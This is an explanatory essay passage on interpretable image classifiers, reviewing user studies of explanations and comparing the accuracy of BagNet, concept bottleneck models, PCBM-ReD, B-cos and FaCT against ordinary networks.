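Laypeople often lack the knowledge to check a label, so the same explanation can help them with household objects and harm them with dog breeds. Experts have that knowledge, but it protects them less than one might expect, as the clinicians with the biased model show. Knowing how the methods work may not help either. Nguyen and colleagues repeated their ImageNet test with 11 machine learning researchers. The six who saw nearest examples were right 76.7% of the time, compared with 76.1% for laypeople, and the five who saw Grad-CAM were right 68.0% of the time,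 compared with 72.6%. The sample is too small to conclude more than that the researchers had no large advantage.

Professional experience also made less difference than expected in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025), which gave radiographers and students several forms of AI feedback on X-rays. The radiographers were slightly but not significantly more accurate than the students. Both groups used their own devices, in poorer viewing conditions than in a clinic, which may have hidden some of the radiographers' skill.

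### Three radiologists and 50 crowd workers

Experts are expensive, so studies of them tend to be small. *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* (2026) reports that Grad-CAM heatmaps raised radiologists' accuracy from 96.7% to 99.9%, which would cut their mistakes on 912 images from about 30 to one. The study had three radiologists, who each read every scan first without the heatmap and then with it. A second look alone might have caught many of those mistakes.

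*An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy* (2025) is better designed in one respect, because it separates the effect of the AI's answer from that of its explanation. Eye doctors graded photographs of the retina without AI, then with a BagNet's prediction, then with boxes around the patches that contributed most to the prediction. But only six doctors took part, and three of them were among the paper's authors.

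Other studies leave out the most important cases, those in which the model is wrong. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) acknowledges that its participants received only correct advice. Any explanation that made people more likely to follow advice would therefore have raised their accuracy, so the study could not measure *over-reliance*, the habit of accepting a model's wrong answers.

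In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images. They excluded another 90 because no health professional had judged the explanations. They class any study with fewer than ten clinicians as having a high risk of bias, a threshold they admit is somewhat arbitrary. Heatmaps improved clinicians' opinions of a system more often than their decisions. In several cases, explanations based on examples and concepts were associated with improvements in both. They call this evidence "methodologically fragile".

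Much of the work on medical AI does not test whether users understand explanations. *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support* (2026) found that 15 of 20 studies of AI for bedside imaging did not mention explanations, and that none tested whether clinicians understood them. Large groups of physicians are also hard to assemble. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), a randomised experiment on language models rather than CNNs, had 23 to 30 physicians in each group.

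Crowd workers are much easier to recruit, but they have no stake in the answer and usually no knowledge of the subject. They also spend little time with the model. A Grad-CAM study in HIVE took 6.9 minutes on average and a ProtoPNet study 13.6, including the instructions. By contrast, 19 of the 20 Merlin users opened the app at least once a week. Several had tried to fool it with other animals' calls or their own bird impressions, and two had removed the location or trimmed a recording to see whether the answer changed. Without any explanation from the app, they were working out when it fails. A study that lasts a few minutes can't show whether a heatmap or a prototype would have helped them do this faster.

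## Does an interpretable vision model have to be less accurate?

HIVE asked people how much extra accuracy would make them give up explanations, which assumes that getting explanations means losing some accuracy. If so, anyone who wants an interpretable vision model has to accept more mistakes. Otherwise, there is much less reason to train an uninterpretable model and try to explain it afterwards.

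### A chart without data

The best-known picture of the trade-off comes from DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, which started a four-year programme on explainable AI in 2017. Gunning (2016), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, showed prospective applicants an early version of the chart, which ranks types of model by performance and explainability. Deep learning ranks first for performance and last for explainability, and decision trees rank the opposite way. Gunning labelled the explainability axis "notional". Gunning and Aha (2019), in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, also call the graph notional, but they write that there seems to be an inherent tension between the two qualities, which the programme was meant to reduce. When the programme ended in 2021, its managers had found some evidence that explainability can improve performance,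 because training a system to produce explanations gives it more to learn from.

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) objects that the chart of accuracy against interpretability has no data behind it and no units on its axes. She also questions whether it is fair to compare a decision-tree method from 1984 with a deep network from 2018. She objects to judging models on a fixed dataset because, in practice, people look at the results, repair the data and train again, and an interpretable model makes the faults easier to find. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, but interpreting the results and reprocessing the data improved performance significantly.

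She uses "myth" only for the claim that interpretable models are *necessarily* less accurate, so one accurate and interpretable model is enough to refute it for a given task. One of her examples is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to predict reoffending from more than 130 factors. Three if-then rules about age, sex and previous offences had error rates similar to those of COMPAS on data from a Florida county.

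She also argues that a separate, post-hoc explanation must be wrong somewhere, because one that matched the model perfectly could replace it. That holds for explanations that try to reproduce the whole model. A description of the kind Smolensky called incomplete covers only part of what a network does, and can be correct about that part.

### How much of the argument applies to images

Most of Rudin's evidence comes from tables of data whose columns already represent concepts, such as age and previous offences. A vision model receives brightness values and has to learn anything like a concept from them. Rudin acknowledges that the choice of algorithm does affect performance in image and speech recognition, and that it makes no sense to simplify a model by restricting it to a few pixels. For images, she claims only that some forms of interpretability can be built in without losing accuracy.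 Her example is ProtoPNet, which she helped develop and describes as about as accurate as the networks it was derived from.

She also gives a general reason to expect accurate interpretable models. The *Rashomon set* is the set of models that do almost as well as the best one. If L(f) is the error of model f, f* is the best model in a family F, and θ is a small tolerance, the set is

$$R_\theta=\{f\in F:\ L(f)\le L(f^*)+\theta\}$$

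Because data are finite, many quite different models may be about equally accurate. Rudin suspects that a large and varied set of such models will usually contain a simple one, though she presents this as a theory, not an established result.

The theory is less reassuring for pictures. With 1,000 test cases and an accuracy of 90%, chance can move a result by almost two points either way, so it is hard to tell which of two models is better when they differ by two points. On the 50,000 pictures that researchers use to test ImageNet models, chance moves a result of 80% by only about a third of a point, so a gap of one point is probably real. The larger difficulty is that the set of equally accurate models can contain a simple one only if the family it is drawn from does. There are short rules about age and previous offences, but nobody has a short rule about pixels that recognises a dog. A thousand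 equally accurate CNNs might all be unreadable. Researchers therefore have to decide what "readable" should mean for a picture and build a network that meets that definition, and the designs below define it differently.

### Adding up small patches

Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, use "interpretability" for one thing only, a clear view of how a network combines evidence from small patches. Their BagNet is a ResNet-50 in which 1×1 filters replace many of the 3×3 filters. As a result, a unit in the last convolutional layer depends on a square of the picture only 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide. The network computes each patch's evidence $e_k(p)$ for class k and averages it over all P patches:

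$$s_k=\frac{1}{P}\sum_{p} e_k(p)$$

Suppose five patches of a photograph show two bicycle wheels, a frame, a saddle and some grass, and their evidence for "bicycle" is 6, 6, 3, 2 and 0. The score is their average, 3.4. A picture of five loose wheels would score 6, because the score doesn't depend on how the parts fit together.

The strongest patches show that BagNets rely on some odd cues. BagNets often recognise the tench, a large fish, by fingers in front of a greenish background, because anglers like to be photographed holding one up. One picture of a cleaver was misclassified as a "Granny Smith" because the edges of some sliced cucumber looked like apple.

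BagNet's top five answers included the right class for 87.6% of ImageNet pictures with 33-pixel patches and 80.5% with 17-pixel patches, the latter about the level of AlexNet. An ordinary VGG-16 reaches 90.1% and deeper networks do better, so BagNets are less accurate, and Brendel and Bethge describe trading a bit of accuracy for interpretability. BagNets are also slower, processing about 155 pictures a second against 570 for ResNet-50.

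The loss of accuracy may be modest because ordinary networks work partly as BagNet does. Brendel and Bethge masked the 100 small squares that BagNet's heatmaps rated highest and gave the pictures to an ordinary ResNet-50. The average probability it assigned to the leading class fell to 0.29. When they instead chose the squares with four attribution methods applied to ResNet-50 itself, the probability fell only to between 0.38 and 0.55.

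BagNet's averaging is completely transparent, but each patch's evidence still comes from a deep network with 2,048 features. A user can learn that a patch of fur added 4 to the "husky" score, but not which properties of the fur mattered. HIVE's participants often couldn't even tell from the heatmaps which class BagNet had chosen.

### From picture to concepts to class

A *concept bottleneck model* first predicts a list of concepts that people chose in advance, then predicts the class from those concepts alone. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) built such models for two tasks. For 200 species of bird in the CUB dataset, they used an Inception-v3 network and 112 yes-or-no attributes, such as wing colour. For knee X-rays, they used a ResNet-18 and ten findings that radiologists use to grade arthritis, such as bone spurs.

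The attraction is that a user can correct a concept and see the prediction change. In an invented case with two species and two concepts, a shadow falls across a red-winged blackbird's shoulder, and the network scores "black wings" at 0.9 but "red shoulder" at only 0.1.

| Species | Weight of "black wings" | Weight of "red shoulder" | Score as predicted | Score after correcting "red shoulder" to 1 |
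|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red-winged blackbird | 1 | 4 | 0.9 + 0.4 = 1.3 | 0.9 + 4 = 4.9 |
| Brewer's blackbird | 2 | −2 | 1.8 − 0.2 = 1.6 | 1.8 − 2 = −0.2 |

The model first answers "Brewer's blackbird". A user who can see the red patch but doesn't know the species corrects the answer by changing one number, which no heatmap allows.

Koh and colleagues trained the two parts in different ways. In the *independent* version, the second part learns from the true concept labels. In the *sequential* version, it learns from the first part's predictions. The *joint* version trains both parts together and minimises

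$$L_{\text{class}}+\lambda\sum_j L_j$$

where $L_{\text{class}}$ is the error in the final answer, $L_j$ is the error in concept j, and λ sets how much the concepts count.

| Training | Knee X-rays, typical error in the grade (0 to 3) | Birds, wrong species |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |

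On the knee task, the interpretable models were no less accurate than the ordinary network, and the sequential version needed only about a quarter of the data to match it. This task is close to ideal for the method because radiologists use the same ten findings to assess the grade. On the bird task, the independent version made over a third more mistakes than the ordinary network. Koh and colleagues call the results comparable overall, which seems too favorable a description of the bird results.

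The bottleneck models became more accurate than the ordinary network when each species was pasted onto one kind of background for training and onto different kinds for testing. The ordinary network got 62.7% of the test images wrong, while the bottleneck models got 48% to 50% wrong. A concept such as "black wings" occurs in many species and so on many backgrounds, which makes the background less useful as a shortcut for recognizing it.

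They also simulated corrections, without a radiologist working with the model. Replacing two of the ten knee findings with their true values reduced the typical error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. The true values came mostly from a single radiologist's reading, so part of the gain comes from that radiologist's knowledge.

### When a concept score carries more than the concept

A concept score is a number, and a number can hold more than a yes or a no. Suppose two species have exactly the same labelled attributes, including black wings. With honest yes-or-no concepts, no classifier could separate them. But the network might learn to give "black wings" a score of 0.93 for the first species and 0.97 for the second. The next layer can then compute

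$$100\times(\text{score}-0.95)$$

which is −2 for the first species and +2 for the second, and classify every picture correctly. The user sees "black wings: yes" both times. This is *leakage*: the concept score carries extra information that its name doesn't mention.

Rounding the scores reveals the leakage, but checking whether the concepts are right does not, because both scores correctly indicate black wings. After rounding, both scores are 1, the formula gives +5, and the model predicts the second species every time. If the species are equally common, its accuracy falls from 100% to 50%. Correcting the concept by hand to its true value of 1 has the same effect. Two practical measures of leakage are therefore how much accuracy a model loses when its scores are rounded, and whether true concept values make its answers better or worse.

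Koh and colleagues report results of the second kind. When they reduced λ from 1 to 0.01 for the knee X-rays, replacing the predicted findings with true ones slightly increased the error. For the birds, the joint model closed about two thirds of the accuracy gap between the sequential model and the ordinary network. But it was the one model that corrections failed to improve, even though its concept error, at 3.1%, was the lowest of the three.

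We would expect that pattern if the joint model had regained accuracy by passing on subsymbolic information through outputs labelled as concepts, but the pattern doesn't prove that it did. The bird models pass on unbounded scores instead of probabilities, so Koh and colleagues had to choose a somewhat arbitrary value for "yes", which they think partly explains the failure. When they passed on probabilities instead, corrections worked better, but the error rose from 19.9% to 22.4%. They suspect the error rose because probabilities make training harder. Less room for leakage would also raise the error, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

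Each remedy has a drawback. Training the second part on true yes-or-no labels removes the training pressure to encode extra information in the scores, but accuracy on the birds was four points lower than with joint training. A larger λ has a similar aim. Adding concepts reduces the need for leakage, but someone has to think of them and label them. A developer can also add an open side channel from the picture to the answer, which makes the use of unnamed information explicit. Koh and colleagues point out that this channel may also respond to the concept a user is trying to correct, so the correction may not have its full effect.

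### Choosing the words afterwards

Newer bottleneck models avoid hand-labelled concepts. Gong, Zhang and Dou (2026), in *Concepts from Representations*, start from CLIP's image encoder, which is a vision transformer, so their results say little directly about CNNs. Their method, PCBM-ReD, works in these steps:

1. A sparse autoencoder finds recurring features in the encoder's output.
2. A language model that accepts images describes the pictures that activate each feature most. It then scores the resulting phrases, with instructions to favour visible, distinctive things and reject shortcuts such as the background.
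3. An algorithm selects phrases whose CLIP text vectors, added together in suitable amounts, best rebuild the picture vectors.
4. The model writes each new picture as a sum of a few phrase vectors, discards the remainder, and predicts the class from the sum.

On ImageNet, PCBM-ReD was right 84.5% of the time, compared with 83.9% for a *linear probe*, a single layer that predicts the class directly from the same encoder's output. Averaged over 11 collections, PCBM-ReD was slightly less accurate than the probe, at 87.0% against 87.4%. It was ahead on two of them and behind on nine, with the largest gaps on skin tumours (1.8 points) and satellite pictures (1.7 points).

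So describing pictures through words reduces accuracy very little here, but the meanings of the words may not be the reason. If the selected phrases point in enough independent directions, some mixture of them will rebuild any picture vector, whatever the phrases mean. The limit on how many phrases each picture may use keeps the method from being trivial. When the ban on shortcuts leaves the list without words for the background, the closest mixture of the remaining words may still carry any background information in CLIP's vector.

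### Making every contribution add up

A B-cos network has no list of words. Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2022), in *B-cos Networks*, changed the basic operation of the network so that its scores break down exactly into contributions from pixels. A B-cos unit computes the usual weighted sum and multiplies it by a measure of how well the input x matches the direction of the weights:

$$(\hat w\cdot x)\,\times\,|\cos(\hat w,x)|^{B-1}$$

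Here ŵ is the list of weights, scaled to length 1, and B is a number greater than 1. With B = 2 and an input of length 10, a cosine of 0.9 gives an output of 9 × 0.9 = 8.1, while a cosine of 0.3 gives 3 × 0.3 = 0.9. Because a poor match produces very little output, training pushes the weights to line up with important patterns in the pictures.

For any one picture, the second factor is just a number, so each layer multiplies its input by a table of numbers. The tables for all the layers combine into one that turns pixels directly into class scores. The resulting heatmap is exact in a way that Grad-CAM usually isn't.

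However, the table is different for every picture. Take weights of (1, 0), B = 2 and an input of two pixels, (3, 4). The weighted sum is 3 and the cosine is 3/5, so the score is 1.8. The heatmap assigns all 1.8 to the first pixel and none to the second. But if the second pixel drops from 4 to 0, the cosine rises to 1 and the score to 3, so the second pixel was lowering the score even though its contribution was shown as zero. An exact account of one score therefore doesn't show how the score will change when the picture does, which people need to know to predict what the network will do.

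A B-cos heatmap also shows where the evidence is but not what it is. In *FaCT*, Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025) try to show both. They place a sparse autoencoder inside a trained B-cos network and pass only its reconstruction to the next layer. The network therefore has to use the autoencoder's dictionary entries to reach its answer, whereas most research uses sparse autoencoders to describe a network from outside. The dictionaries have 8,192 or 16,384 entries, of which usually 16 or 32 can be active at each position. Each class score is the sum of the entries' contributions, and each entry's activation is a sum of contributions from pixels.

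In one example, FaCT labelled a basketball picture "volleyball". Its entries for balls, jerseys and limbs supported both answers, which makes the confusion understandable. The researchers had named these entries themselves. When they had CLIP-Dissect suggest names from a list of common English words, the best of its top three suggestions was "flexible" for the limbs and "rugby" for a person in a sports shirt.

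Parchami-Araghi and colleagues consider concept bottlenecks' explanations often unfaithful, citing Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, among others. FaCT's entries have no labels fixed in advance, so they can't leak in quite the same sense. But some are hard to call concepts. In the earlier layers, a handful of entries were active in every picture, and deleting them made accuracy collapse. No user could recognise anything in these entries, though they are part of the exact sum. The researchers think they store something like the average activation.

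### What 38 volunteers rated

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues drew 200 entries at random from a FaCT based on DenseNet-121, half from an early layer and half from a late one, along with 60 ordinary B-cos channels. Volunteers saw the ten pictures that most activated each one and rated from 1 to 5 how interpretable and consistent it was. The researchers received 38 complete responses from ten groups, each with 46 questions. For every FaCT entry, one group saw the pictures with heatmaps and another saw them without.

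Participants found FaCT's entries much more interpretable than the B-cos channels at both depths. Heatmaps also raised the ratings, by about half a point on average for the early entries. The rating for an entry representing upward curves rose by 2.5 points, presumably because it is hard to tell from ten whole photographs that the curves are what they have in common.

The gain from heatmaps is probably smaller than it looks. The published comparison covers only entries that scored 2.5 or less without heatmaps, and each group had about four raters. Some of those scores must have been low by chance, and would have risen with a new group of raters even without heatmaps. The comparison with B-cos channels doesn't have this problem.

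The ratings also measure impressions. Volunteers were told, reasonably, that a concept can be interpretable even if it is hard to put into words, so a high rating doesn't mean that anyone could name the entry. They saw only the pictures that activated it most strongly, and they never predicted an answer or looked for a mistake.

### How large is the gap?

The next table compares interpretable models with ordinary ones built on the same backbone. For PCBM-ReD, the ordinary model is the linear probe. The B-cos results come from *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers* (Böhle, Singh and colleagues, 2023).

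| Model | Dataset and backbone | Interpretable | Ordinary | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck, independent | CUB, Inception-v3 | 76.0% | 82.5% | −6.5 |
| Concept bottleneck, joint | CUB, Inception-v3 | 80.1% | 82.5% | −2.4 |
| B-cos | ImageNet, DenseNet-121 | 73.6% | 74.4% | −0.8 |
| B-cos | ImageNet, DenseNet-201 | 75.6% | 76.9% | −1.3 |
| B-cos | ImageNet, ConvNeXt-Tiny | 77.5% | 82.5% | −5.0 |
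| B-cos | ImageNet, ConvNeXt-Base | 79.7% | 84.1% | −4.4 |
| PCBM-ReD | ImageNet, CLIP ViT-L/14 (transformer) | 84.5% | 83.9% | +0.6 |
| PCBM-ReD | CUB, CLIP ViT-L/14 (transformer) | 84.8% | 84.5% | +0.3 |

The B-cos design lowers accuracy by about one point on DenseNets, an older family of CNNs, and by four or five on ConvNeXts, which are newer and more accurate. Designers tuned ConvNeXt and its training for ordinary layers, so a B-cos version may lose some of that benefit. Whatever the reason, researchers can make interpretability appear to reduce accuracy very little by testing it only on an older backbone.

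Training time also matters. In *B-cos Networks*, a B-cos DenseNet-121 reached 74.4% and closed the gap with the ordinary network after 200 rounds of training with an improved schedule. But the ordinary network was a ready-made one that hadn't had the same treatment. Rudin's complaint about comparing a method from 1984 with one from 2018 applies here too, except that the interpretable network has the advantage.

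FaCT is up to three percentage points less accurate than the B-cos network it is built on. If this loss adds to the B-cos network's own, a version based on DenseNet-121 could be almost four points below the ordinary network. On a collection of bird images, FaCT lost less than one point to its B-cos network. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues also cite results below 77% on that collection for ProtoPNet, its successor Deformable ProtoPNet and an ordinary ResNet-34. These results fit Rudin's description of ProtoPNet as approximately as accurate as ordinary networks, but they don't show how large the difference is.

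PCBM-ReD reports the most favourable result, but its comparison is also the least demanding. Both models use the same frozen encoder, so the comparison measures only the accuracy lost by making the last step interpretable. The encoder does most of the processing and remains as hard to interpret as before.

Rudin proposes that organisations introducing an opaque model for important decisions should have to report how accurate interpretable models were on the same task. The table suggests that such a rule would also have to specify the backbone and training, because otherwise an organisation could choose them to get the result it preferred.

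### Interpretable by which measure?

These comparisons quantify accuracy but not interpretability, and the size of the trade-off depends on both.

If interpretability is measured by the length of a set of rules, there is a trade-off for a given network, because shorter rules usually match it less well. Changing how the network is trained can make the rules both shorter and a closer match, as Elite BackProp did, but the best rules for classifying ten kinds of room were still clearly less accurate than the CNN.

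If interpretability means how well people understand single units, there is hardly any trade-off with accuracy. Zimmermann and colleagues' nine networks differed greatly in size and training, but people understood their units about equally well. On that evidence, making a network less accurate would not make its units clearer.

If the measure is how well people do with the model, an interpretable model has to make up for its lower accuracy. An ordinary ConvNeXt-Tiny makes 17.5 mistakes per 100 pictures and the B-cos version makes 22.5. Users would have to correct five more mistakes per 100 with the B-cos version than with the ordinary one, without changing any correct answers to wrong ones. The results in HIVE give little reason to expect that. People using BagNet's heatmaps for birds rejected 42% of the wrong predictions but also 24% of the right ones. At those rates, users of a model that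 makes 22.5 mistakes per 100 would reject about 10 mistakes and 19 correct answers.

Corrections to a concept bottleneck are more promising, because the user supplies a fact about the picture and doesn't have to judge the prediction as a whole. With the knee X-rays, two such facts were enough to make the model clearly better than the ordinary network. But Koh and colleagues took those facts from existing labels and applied them automatically. A user would first have to notice which of the ten findings was wrong.
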